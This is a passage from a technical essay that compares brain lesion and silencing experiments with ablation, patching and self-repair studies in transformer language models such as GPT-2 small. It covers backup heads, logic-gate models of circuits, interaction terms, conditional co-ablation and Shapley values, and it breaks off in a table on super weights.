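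Critics such as Walter Hunter objected that rats use several senses to find their way through a maze. If three areas of cortex each handled one kind of cue, and a rat made ten more errors for each cue it lost, destroying any one area would add ten errors and destroying any two would add twenty. The impairment would then depend on the size of the lesion and not its location, as Lashley found, even though each area was fully specialised and none could replace another. The equipotentiality would come from the maze, which makes all three areas equally important. In a task that rats could solve only by sight, only the visual area would matter.

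Lashley replied by destroying the visual cortex of rats that were already blind. They still became worse at running a maze, so the area must have contributed something besides sight. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it does not show that other areas could do the same job, because the visual cortex may have had a second specialised role.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers ablate layers of a language model and score it on a broad benchmark. If the score falls further as more layers are removed, regardless of which ones, the layers could be interchangeable or the benchmark could draw on many separate abilities.

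### Silencing one hemisphere

Light-based silencing is much more precise than surgery and lasts only as long as the experimenter chooses. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, recorded neurons in mice preparing to lick left or right. Before the mouse moves, many premotor cortex neurons fire at different rates depending on which way it is about to lick. This difference, called selectivity, indicates that the cortex is holding a plan.

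The researchers silenced the premotor cortex on one side of the brain while the mouse was waiting to move. When they stopped, the activity encoding the planned movement quickly recovered, including the detailed patterns that lead to a particular movement. After they silenced both sides, selectivity for the planned movement did not return. They concluded that the intact hemisphere had supplied the missing information, because a network cannot restore information that has been lost from all its parts.

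They also cut the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain preparatory activity independently. According to *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, silencing one side has little effect on activity in the other. The two hemispheres are therefore more like the toy duplicates network, in which both components are active all along, than like the dormant backup. The compensation occurs in the silenced hemisphere, when it regains its plan from the other.

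The other hemisphere may not be the only source. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* (2019) disrupted premotor activity by stimulating neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The activity quickly returned, even after stimulation on both sides. The researchers suggest that other cortical regions, or the basal ganglia deeper in the brain, may have kept the information. This is compatible with the earlier result, because disturbing the premotor cortex through the cerebellum may leave more of the plan intact than silencing it directly.

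An experimenter who silenced only one hemisphere and looked at the mouse's final choice could easily conclude that the premotor cortex is unnecessary for planning.

### When silencing does more harm than destruction

Brief silencing can also make a region look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work from the same laboratory had shown that rats could still perform this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the team injected five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, the rats' timing and paw movements were severely disrupted, even though the drug reached far less cortex than the earlier lesions had destroyed.

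One rat had both treatments. It performed badly under the lowest dose of the drug, but ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex, it performed as well as before. It had not practised in between, so it could not have relearned the skill. Activating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, so the disruption was not specific to silencing.

To find out why, the researchers turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A region called HVC generates the timing of the song and receives input from another region, Nif. After the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later with almost unchanged songs. When they silenced Nif with muscimol in five others, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but produced the unstructured sounds typical of young birds or of adults without an HVC. Injecting the drug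 slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug spreading to HVC.

The two-day delay could have hidden a temporary loss after the lesion, so the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In four birds, they destroyed more than 80% of it. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal within a day or two, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third day. The more of Nif the researchers had destroyed, the more HVC activity changed at first.

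Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC neurons adjusted their own sensitivity to return to their usual level of activity, a process called homeostasis. They modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. For example, a neuron might need an input of 10 to fire, and receive 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif. Without Nif, it receives only 8 and the song stops. If its threshold then drifts down to 7.5, the chain works again. The model predicted that songs would slow down and often break off early before recovering, and the birds' songs did both. This supports the explanation, although the researchers could not exclude others.

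A region is permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but not its information, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. In songbirds, Nif appears to be permissive for adult song but may be instructive when a young bird learns its song. Similarly, rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever-pressing skill but not to perform it later.

This role for the motor cortex may not extend to all movements. Aparicio, Ghuman and colleagues (2026), in *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension*, note that no evidence shows practice makes the motor cortex dispensable in macaques. They propose that the apparent difference between species comes from the tasks tested, because pressing a lever needs less fine control than grasping.

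Zero ablation can produce the same kind of error in a language model, because later layers may rely on a component's average output, much as HVC relies on its usual level of input from Nif. An experimenter can supply that average immediately with mean ablation, whereas HVC had to adjust to the loss of its usual input over hours and days.

### A spiking network that compensates without learning

HVC's recovery involves lasting changes in its neurons. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, showed that a network can also compensate for neuron death immediately, without changing its connections.

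In the simplest example, two neurons represent a number by the sum of their firing rates. To represent 300, each fires 150 times a second. If one dies and the other keeps firing at the same rate, the sum drops to 150. If the survivor doubles its rate, the sum remains 300, and whatever reads the sum does not have to change.

To decide what the survivor should do, Barrett and colleagues define a quantity for the network to keep as small as possible:

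*E* = (*x* − *x̂*)² + β × cost

Here *x* is the true signal, *x̂* is the value represented by the neurons, and β sets the importance of saving effort. In this example, effort is the sum of the squared firing rates, so identical neurons represent a given value with the least effort when they fire at equal rates. For *n* identical neurons, *E* is smallest when *x̂* = *nx*/(*n* + β). If β is 0.01, two neurons represent 300 as 298.5, and a single neuron represents it as 297.0. The surviving neuron therefore compensates almost fully, but falls slightly short because it has to fire faster, which takes more effort.

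The network reaches this solution through a simple rule, that a neuron fires only if its spike reduces *E*. Suppose that each spike adds *D* to *x̂*, and ignore the cost. A spike then reduces the squared error if

(*x* − *x̂* − *D*)² < (*x* − *x̂*)², or equivalently *D*(*x* − *x̂*) > *D*²/2

The left side of the second inequality is the neuron's voltage and the right side is its threshold. If *D* is 1, for example, the neuron fires whenever *x̂* is more than half a unit too low. Both neurons' voltages equal the same error, so when either fires, it reduces the error and thereby inhibits the other. If one dies, that inhibition disappears, the error builds up in the survivor twice as fast, and the survivor fires twice as often. It still follows the same rule and does not need to detect that the other has died.

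The rule also works in a larger simulated network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, which still represented its signal accurately after Barrett and colleagues removed three quarters of each group. Excitation carries the signal and inhibition carries the network's current estimate, so the two balance when the estimate is accurate. Removing excitatory neurons weakens the inhibition, which lets the remaining excitatory neurons fire more until the balance returns.

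### Why redundancy is not enough

A network needs some redundancy to compensate. Barrett and colleagues simulated four neurons that each covered a different quarter of all directions. When they removed one, the others could not improve the estimate and did not change. They compare this to the system that crickets and cockroaches use to sense wind. In experiments on cockroaches, destroying one neuron in this system did not significantly change the firing of the others.

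But redundancy does not guarantee compensation. In the two-neuron example, the surviving neuron can always fire 300 times a second, but if nothing connected it to its partner or to the error, it would stay at 150 and the estimate would halve. The remaining neurons must also be able to represent what is missing. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a neuron that pushes the estimate up cannot also push it down.

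Compensation fails at a point that Barrett and colleagues call the recovery boundary. They demonstrated it with a network of 32 neurons representing two signals. The network tolerated the loss of a quarter of its neurons. After they removed half, including every neuron that could represent negative values of the first signal, the network failed to represent that signal whenever it was negative, but still represented the second signal well. At the boundary, inhibition exceeds excitation in some neurons, and those neurons cannot correct the error by firing.

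How many neurons a network can lose before it fails depends on which neurons die and how fast the others can fire. When Barrett and colleagues removed neurons at random, the same network tolerated losses of 70–80%. When its neurons could fire at most 80 spikes a second, it tolerated only 40–50%. A network can therefore lose many neurons without apparent harm and then fail after losing one more. Barrett and colleagues speculate that this may be why diseases such as Alzheimer's can destroy many neurons before symptoms appear.

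Some animal data fit the model. Goldfish hold their eyes to the right or left using neurons on both sides of the hindbrain. When researchers silenced the left side, the fish could still hold their eyes to the right but not to the left, as the model predicts for a network that has lost all its neurons of one type. In the visual cortex of cats, silencing neurons that prefer edges moving in one direction made other neurons respond more to that direction. But some neurons responded less, which the standard version of the model did not reproduce.

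The spiking network model's most distinctive prediction is that compensation should begin faster than neurons fire. The drugs in the cat experiments act too slowly to test this or to exclude learning. Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues (2015), in *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference*, describe an alternative in which connections keep drifting at random while learning pulls them towards values that suit the network's inputs. The process that maintains the network can therefore also repair it. Both models predict recovery, but only the first could recover with its connections frozen.

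HVC took hours to recover in the finch experiments, but this is weak evidence against immediate compensation because the damage was to Nif, which supplies HVC with input. In the spiking network, the lost neurons are some of those that share the network's work. A fairer test would destroy some HVC neurons and record the rest over the next few milliseconds.

### How far the comparison with transformers goes

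The spiking network and a transformer with fixed weights can both compensate without learning, by applying their existing rules to altered activity. In the terms used for the dose experiments on language models, the surviving neuron is an active helper rather than a dormant backup. Correcting a shared error also resembles the process in Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis, in which later components correct the error left by earlier ones.

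However, Barrett and colleagues chose their network's connections so that each spike would reduce the shared error. Nobody designed a transformer's heads to do this, and some heads respond to damage in ways that make its effects worse. The spiking model therefore shows that a network can compensate without learning, but it is not evidence that language models compensate in the same way.

The clearest difference between the spiking network and a transformer is feedback. Each neuron in the spiking network can affect the others and respond to them in turn, so the network keeps correcting its estimate until the error is small. In a transformer, information passes through the layers only once for each token, so heads in the same layer as an ablated head, or in earlier layers, cannot respond to its loss. This may be one reason self-repair in language models is often partial. A transformer gets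 some feedback when it writes longer text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Self-repair experiments mostly score a single next token, so they would miss any correction that took several tokens.

The slow animal experiments are a poor guide to self-repair because plasticity can change the brain during recovery. The rats that regained their grasp after a stroke are more like the retrained DistilBERT than like GPT-2 small without its name movers. The mice in the experiment by Li and colleagues recovered at a speed closer to that of self-repair, but they regained their plan only after the silencing ended, whereas an ablated head stays ablated for the rest of the run.

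Off-target effects occur in both brains and transformers, but they are much easier to identify in a transformer. An experimenter can record every later component, hold any of them at its original value and compare several replacement values on the same sentence. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* points out that in animals, researchers rarely measure the indirect effects of silencing on the rest of the brain. For example, silencing the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, makes activity in the cortex collapse, so a behaviour that fails at that moment could depend on computations in either region.

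## What single and joint lesions can establish

Even a lesion with no off-target effects shows what a component does only when the rest of the network is in a particular state. For example, anyone who says whether a backup head such as 10.2 in GPT-2 small matters has to specify whether the name mover heads are intact.

### Necessity and sufficiency

With the other components in a given state, a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if supplying its normal output produces the behaviour.

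In the toy duplicates network, where the output is the larger of A and B, A is unnecessary while B is present and necessary once B is gone. To find out whether A is sufficient, an experimenter has to remove B first, because the network succeeds with or without A while B is there. Different experiments therefore test different claims:

| Experiment | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Ablate A and let the others respond | A is necessary in a network that can compensate |
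| Ablate A and hold later components at their intact outputs | A is necessary when nothing compensates |
| Ablate B, then A as well | A is necessary once B is gone |
| Ablate everything except A | A is sufficient alone |
| Run the network on altered text and put A's normal output back | A is sufficient to restore the answer in that run |

Published claims of necessity usually rest on the first of these experiments, which a component with a good backup fails.

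### Overdetermination and pre-emption

The toy duplicates network is a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, and the dormant backup is a case of pre-emption. Two lamps in a stairwell illustrate the difference. In overdetermination, both lamps are on and each is bright enough to light the stairwell, so switching off either one leaves the stairwell lit. Someone who counted a lamp as a cause only if the light depended on it would have to conclude that neither lamp lights the stairwell. In pre-emption, the first lamp lights the stairwell and the second has a sensor that turns it on only in the dark. Switching off the first lamp makes no lasting difference, because the second comes on.

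In 2005, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causes that covers both. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if we can fix some other parts of the situation so that the outcome depends on the event. Fixing those parts must not change the outcome as long as the event still happens.

In the case with the sensor, we fix the second lamp in its actual state, off. Switching off the first lamp then leaves the stairwell dark, so the first lamp is a cause of the light. When both lamps are on, we have to fix one of them off, which is not its actual state. The light then depends on the other lamp, so each lamp is a cause. Halpern revised the definition in 2015 to allow other parts to be fixed only in their actual states. Under the revised definition, when both lamps are on, the two together are the cause and each is only part of it.

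Both moves have a counterpart in lesion experiments. Holding later heads at their intact outputs keeps them in their actual state, so a dormant backup can't hide the effect of removing a component. Duplicates require a joint lesion, which puts the other component in a state it was not in. The definition doesn't specify which components to fix, and a network with 144 heads offers many choices.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

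Researchers usually use one of two tests to decide which components belong in a circuit. In the first, they run the network on normal text, replace one component's output, and check whether the answer gets worse. In the second, they run the network on altered text, restore one component's normal output, and check whether the original answer returns. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to explain why the two tests find different components.

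They built a tiny network in which two heads, A₁ and A₂, each write 1 when present and 0 when ablated. A later function converts the sum, *x*, into the output. The functions use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

- OR: output = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)
- AND: output = ReLU(*x* − 1)
- ADDER: output = ReLU(*x*), with A₂ writing 1.5 instead of 1

In the OR gate, the intact sum is 2 and the output is 1. Corrupting A₁ lowers the sum to 1, but the output is still 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. Corrupting A₂ alone also leaves the output at 1, so a search that corrupts one head at a time misses both. If both heads are ablated first, the sum and the output are 0. Restoring either head then raises the output to 1, so a search that restores one head at a time finds both.

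| Gate | Both heads present | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither | Loss from corrupting A₁ | Gain from restoring A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The AND gate gives the opposite result. Corrupting either head destroys the output, but restoring one head does not recover it while the other is still corrupted. Both tests detect the heads in an ADDER.

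Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both blind spots in GPT-2 small. They ranked all 144 heads on the name task by each test, using text with three unrelated names as the altered version. The four backup heads that copy names much as the name movers do ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by corruption. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads were all in the top 26 by corruption, but only one was in the top 26 by restoration. These heads help signal that a name has occurred twice, and restoring one does little in a run on text where no name repeats.

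Many search methods test connections one at a time and permanently drop any that seem unimportant. In the OR gate, such a search tests A₁, finds no effect and drops it. Corrupting A₂ then reduces the output to 0, so the search keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead. To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with each method, using different random seeds. One method learns which connections to keep. When it used corruption alone, two of its 1,000-connection circuits for the name task differed, on average, in about 90 more connections than when it combined both tests.

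The gates also explain why the smallest set of components that performs a task can differ from the smallest set whose removal abolishes it. Suppose one part of a network needs both A₁ and A₂, another part needs either A₃ or A₄, and the output adds the two parts together. A₁, A₂ and A₃ are enough to produce the full output, but removing all three leaves the second part working through A₄. Removing A₁, A₃ and A₄ eliminates the output, even with A₂ intact.

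Chen and colleagues label a connection as part of an OR gate if only restoration reveals it, an AND gate if only corruption reveals it, and an ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, and one of them combined the three name movers' contributions to the final answer.

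These labels are less secure than the arithmetic behind them, because each depends on where the researchers set the threshold for a connection that matters. When Chen and colleagues made the circuit from restoration much smaller than the one from corruption, they mislabeled more ADDER connections as AND connections, and when they made it much larger, they mislabeled more as OR connections. They therefore kept the two circuits the same size, but this is a convention, not something they measured in the network. They also checked that removing one OR connection changed the output very little, but this check is partly circular, because a connection gets that label only if corrupting it alone seemed unimportant.

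Restoration also works poorly on dormant backups, because it copies a component's output from the intact run, where a fully dormant backup outputs nothing. Chen and colleagues' tiny network does not show this weakness because both of its heads are active in the intact run. In the toy dormant backup network, ablating A makes B rise to 1, and restoring B's normal output would set it back to 0 and destroy the answer. Head 10.2 is a milder case in a real model. From Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, restoring it raises the logit difference by about 0.12, while ablating it once the name movers are gone lowers the difference by 0.31. Combining the two tests can find branches that are active in the intact run, but may miss components that become active only after damage.

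### Patching against ablation

Patching means copying a component's output from a run on one input into a run on another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that ablating a component need not flip the answer even when patching it does, and that this can happen in a network where nothing compensates.

The proof uses an idealised network whose score is a sum of separate contributions. A positive score selects one answer and a negative score the other. Suppose a component contributes *r* on the sentence under test and *d* on a sentence with the opposite answer. Then:

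change in score from patching = *d* − *r*

change in score from ablation = −*r*

The effect of patching a component depends on how its contribution differs between the two sentences, while the effect of ablating it depends on how large its contribution is on one of them. We therefore can't predict the size of either effect from the other.

In Khemais's numerical case, the score on the tested sentence is −1. Two or more components each contribute −0.5 there and +1 on the other sentence. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the answer unchanged. With three such components, the rest of the network must contribute 0.5 to make the total −1, and the joint lesions give these results:

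| Intervention | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Original |
| Patch any one component | 0.5 | Flipped |
| Ablate any one | −0.5 | Original |
| Ablate any two | 0 | Undecided |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Flipped |

Khemais calls this redundancy, but in the terms used for the toy networks it is a distributed function. Every ablation removes the same 0.5, and the losses add up, but they are not visible in a count of flipped answers. Patching has a larger effect because, like the swaps in the dose experiments, it replaces evidence for one answer with evidence for the other. Here, setting a component's contribution to zero moves it a third of the way from its normal value to its value on the other sentence.

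Ablation can also change the answer when patching does not. If a component contributes −2 on both sentences, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score from −1 to 1 and flips the answer. This can happen when a later layer relies on a built-in constant.

Khemais reports the same combination in a small trained transformer, where patching one location pushed the output past what was needed to change the answer, but ablating it left most answers correct. Real networks may not follow the sums exactly, because ablating a head also changes the input to the MLP after it.

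Under the same theory, testing a joint lesion on only one kind of sentence can be misleading. If an experimenter removes everything that distinguishes a Mary sentence from a John sentence, and the removed contributions average zero over the pair, the network must give both sentences the same score, halfway between the two original scores. If these were 3 for the Mary sentence and −1 for the John sentence, both become 1, and the network outputs "Mary" every time. An experimenter who tested only Mary sentences would find no errors and could conclude that the removed components were unnecessary, even though the network could no longer distinguish the two sentences.

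### Interaction terms

The damage from a joint lesion often differs from the total damage of the separate lesions. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

For the two heads in the OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In the AND gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and in the ADDER it is 0. The same formula works for groups of heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers together, the logit difference fell by 0.28. Removing the eight backup heads together lowered it by 0.30, and removing both groups lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than the combined damage from the two separate lesions, 0.58.

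With three components, there is an interaction for each pair and another for all three:

damage(ABC) = damage(A) + damage(B) + damage(C) + *I*(AB) + *I*(AC) + *I*(BC) + *I*(ABC)

Suppose any one of three heads can supply a name. Removing one or two of them does nothing, so the single effects and pair interactions are all zero. Removing all three does all the damage, so the three-way interaction, *I*(ABC), is 1. Testing every head and every pair would miss this interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing any set is the sum of its single effects and interactions. A set of 11 heads has 11 single effects and 2,036 interactions.

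They also found a case in which replacing more heads did less damage. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit with their outputs on unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, but replacing them after the circuit had been replaced raised it by 1.08. These heads therefore shift the output towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name once it has been replaced. This means we can't measure the circuit's contribution by subtracting the effect of the other heads.

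Two heads can have a positive interaction without backing each other up. Ablating head 10.7, which suppresses the correct name, improves the intact model's logit difference by 1.25. Without S-inhibition head 8.6, the improvement is only 0.62. The interaction is about +0.63, the same sign as for duplicates, but it arises because head 10.7 lowers the logit difference less when 8.6 is missing, not because 10.7 performs the same function as 8.6. Conversely, all 36 pairs made up of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads that signal repetition had negative interactions. We would expect this if the earlier heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads, because ablating one head in such a chain reduces the additional damage from ablating another.

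The replacement text also affects how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that this dependence is at most the product of how much the component's output changes between the two texts, how much everything that bypasses the component changes, and how sharply the later calculation curves. When they only swapped the two names, ranking the heads of GPT-2 small by corruption and by restoration gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

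Choosing very similar texts does not remove the problem, however. One of the four induction heads ranks second by corruption when the names are unrelated, but all four drop out of the top 26 when the names are swapped. This makes sense because a sentence with swapped names still repeats a name in the same places. The two tests agree better partly because they no longer test the heads that signal the repetition.

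### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, but an experimenter who already knows one important group can look for heads that become important without it. Gong and colleagues call their method for doing this conditional co-ablation. They choose a primary set *S*, such as the three name movers, and give every other head *u* a score:

score(*u*) = *E*(change from removing *u* after *S* is gone) − *E*(change from removing *u* from the intact network)

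Here *E* measures the size of a change in the logits. If *p*ᵢ is the intact network's probability for token *i* and *v*ᵢ is the change in that token's logit, then

*E* = Σ *p*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)², where *v̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability. For example, suppose the network considers only "Mary", with a probability of 0.8, and "John", with 0.2. If removing a head lowers Mary's logit by 1 and leaves John's alone, *E* is 0.16. If it lowers both by 1, *E* is 0, because the probabilities stay the same. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so the experimenter need not specify the right answer.

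The score measures how much a head's effect changes when *S* is removed, so a head that matters equally before and after gets zero, however important it is. A backup gets a high score because its effect grows.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to identify from measurements of single components in the intact network. Their example has an output of

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

where *q* is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, and *b* is the backup's activation. A third component, *n*, has no effect on anything. In the intact network, *b* and *n* are both 1. The output is 1 whatever happens to either of them, so ablating one changes nothing, and so does adjusting it slightly. Any score based on a component's own activation, its gradient or its ablation effect must therefore rate *b* and *n* equally. Once the primary set is gone, the output equals *b*.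 Ablating *b* now reduces the output from 1 to 0, while ablating *n* still does nothing.

They also prove that the change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set, including three-way and higher-order interactions. The method measures this sum without measuring each interaction separately. The experimenter runs the network intact, with *S* removed, with each candidate removed in turn, and with *S* and each candidate removed together. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 passes through the test prompts. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one graphics processor.

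The main test was how well the ranking separated the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small from the other 133 candidates. Each figure is an area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
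| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation (the difference between the two effects) | 0.941 |
| The same two effects, as a ratio | 0.984 |
| How closely the head's activity follows the name movers' in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |

Most of the gain comes from the before-and-after comparison. When Gong and colleagues applied the same comparison to the best gradient score, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938. Which heads make up the primary set also matters, since matched sets of other heads gave an average AUC of only about 0.40.

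However, the proof covers only measurements of a component on its own. Scores computed on the intact model that use comparisons with the name movers, or knowledge of the task, identify backups about as well as conditional co-ablation does. A high AUC can also occur with a fair number of errors at the top of the list. Only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranks highest are known backups, although the list of known backups is probably incomplete.

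To check whether the selected heads complete the circuit, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit alone, then compared the effects. The difference, which they called incompleteness, was 0.47 logits for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24; with eight random heads, it was 0.50. Adding eight heads chosen only for their effect after the name movers were removed reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of those eight is a known backup. A circuit can therefore match the full model's response without containing the right heads.

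A stricter test compares the logit difference after removing the name movers and the selected heads with the logit difference after removing the name movers and the known backups. On average, the two differed by 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for heads chosen by their effect after the name movers were removed. The 0.99 gap is the smallest of the three but still large for a model whose intact logit difference is 2.57.

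The evidence from other models is mixed. No list of known backups exists for them, so Gong and colleagues used sequences of random tokens that repeat once. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, they ablated the four strongest induction heads, the primary set, together with ten more heads. Choosing the ten by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as choosing them at random. Compared with choosing the next ten strongest induction heads, it did more damage in five models and less in three.

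Averaged over model families, the ratio to random heads was 6.7 for conditional co-ablation and 6.9 for a gradient score that used only the intact model. Comparing the intact and ablated states therefore added little here, possibly because induction heads that share a task are already active in the intact model, leaving few dormant backups to find. Gong and colleagues also tested whether high scores predict how much each head contributes to repair, using four kinds of primary set and three kinds of prompt. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

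### Shapley values and their cost

Conditional co-ablation measures each head in two states of the network. In 2004, Keinan and colleagues proposed a way of analysing lesions that uses every state. It relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with every component removed and adds them back one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the average increase in the output when it is added, over all possible orders.

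In the toy duplicates network, A raises the output from 0 to 1 if it joins before B and adds nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is ½, as is B's. A component that never affects the output has a value of 0. Shapley values can therefore distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, and the experimenter does not have to supply a primary set. The values always add up to the difference between the output of the intact network and the output with everything removed, whereas single ablation effects may not.

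Averaging over all states hides how the components depend on one another, however:

| Network | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Duplicates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dormant backup | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND gate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suppressor | 0.65 | −0.35 |

Of the first four networks, the sum loses half its output when A is removed, the duplicates and the dormant backup lose nothing, and the AND gate loses everything. The Shapley values are the same for all four, so someone planning a lesion could not use them to predict its effect.

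The exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of missing components. That means 2,048 measurements for 11 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144. But researchers can estimate the values from a sample of orders. As Gong and colleagues note, Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) averages a neuron's effect over many combinations of missing components. Even with sampling, a thousand random orders of 144 heads take about 144,000 measurements, roughly 500 times as many as conditional co-ablation.

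If heads are added in random order, about half of the others are still missing when a given head joins. Most of the average therefore comes from badly damaged networks. The heads outside the published circuit help the model when the circuit is present and harm it when the circuit is absent, so a single average for such a head may not describe its effect in either case.

### Choosing which heads to remove together

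Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this work because the experimenter supplies the primary set. The experimenter must first find that set, however, and self-repair makes it harder to find. Name mover 9.9 ranks first among the heads of GPT-2 small when they are ranked by restoration, but only 12th when they are ranked by corruption. An experimenter who chose the primary set by single ablations could easily leave this head out.

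The primary set does not have to be complete. With only one of the three name movers in the set, the AUC was still 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Starting with a few heads whose role is well established therefore seems safer than starting with a long list of candidates.

Without a primary set, the number of combinations to test soon becomes unmanageable. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, which an experimenter could test on a small model. But the name movers and their known backups total 11 heads, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of that size. Larger models have many more heads, and a search over single neurons would be harder still.

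An experimenter can instead search in stages, adding the backups found in one search to the primary set, removing the whole set, and looking for heads that then become important. This could uncover a backup that stays dormant until other backups are gone. But each stage removes more of the network and moves the activations further from any that occur in normal use. A head that becomes important only after 20 others are removed may be a backup for the earlier backups, or it may just be a head that still affects the output of a badly damaged model. Removing random sets of heads that are the same size and do similar damage would help to distinguish the two.

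## Whether any component is the seat of a behaviour

A component is the seat of a behaviour if it produces that behaviour, so that anyone who wants to understand or change the behaviour should look there. This claim is stronger than saying that the behaviour suffers without the component. Researchers use lesions to argue both for and against such claims, and both arguments rely on a premise that is usually left unstated.

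### The two arguments, premise by premise

Let C be a component and B a behaviour. The argument for localisation is:

1. Removing C abolishes B.
2. The removal disturbed nothing else that B needs.
3. Whatever B cannot do without performs B.
4. Therefore C performs B.

The first premise is often overstated. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on word problems by about 40%, a large loss that still left most of the ability in place. Experimenters can correct the premise by reporting the size of the loss.

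The second premise failed in the zebra finches, where silencing Nif also disrupted HVC, and it fails whenever zero ablation removes a constant that later layers depend on. Comparing several replacement values and adding a control disturbance of the same size makes the premise much safer to assume.

The third premise is unstated and false as a general rule. To answer "Mary", GPT-2 small depends on its duplicate-token heads to signal that "John" has occurred twice, but those heads do not select the answer. Lesioning C cannot establish that C is the seat of B, because it shows only that B depends on C. The experimenter also has to show what C contributes, as Wang and colleagues did for the S-inhibition heads by changing the position that those heads indicated.

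The argument against localisation is shorter:

1. Removing C leaves B intact.
2. If C performed B, removing C would damage B.
3. Therefore C does not perform B.

The second premise is false whenever something can replace C, as the name movers show. The first can also fail if the measure is too coarse to detect a loss. Holding later components at the outputs they had in the intact network, or removing the suspected backups as well, makes the argument much stronger. Without those steps, the experiment supports only the conclusion that B does not need C when the rest of the network can change in response.

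A flaw in the argument for one conclusion is not evidence for the opposite conclusion. If removing a component damages a behaviour only through a side effect, the damage doesn't show that the component performs the behaviour, but it may still do so.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Some small lesions do enormous damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. They called this weight a super weight. For comparison, they kept it and removed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

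| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Accuracy at supplying a passage's last word | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
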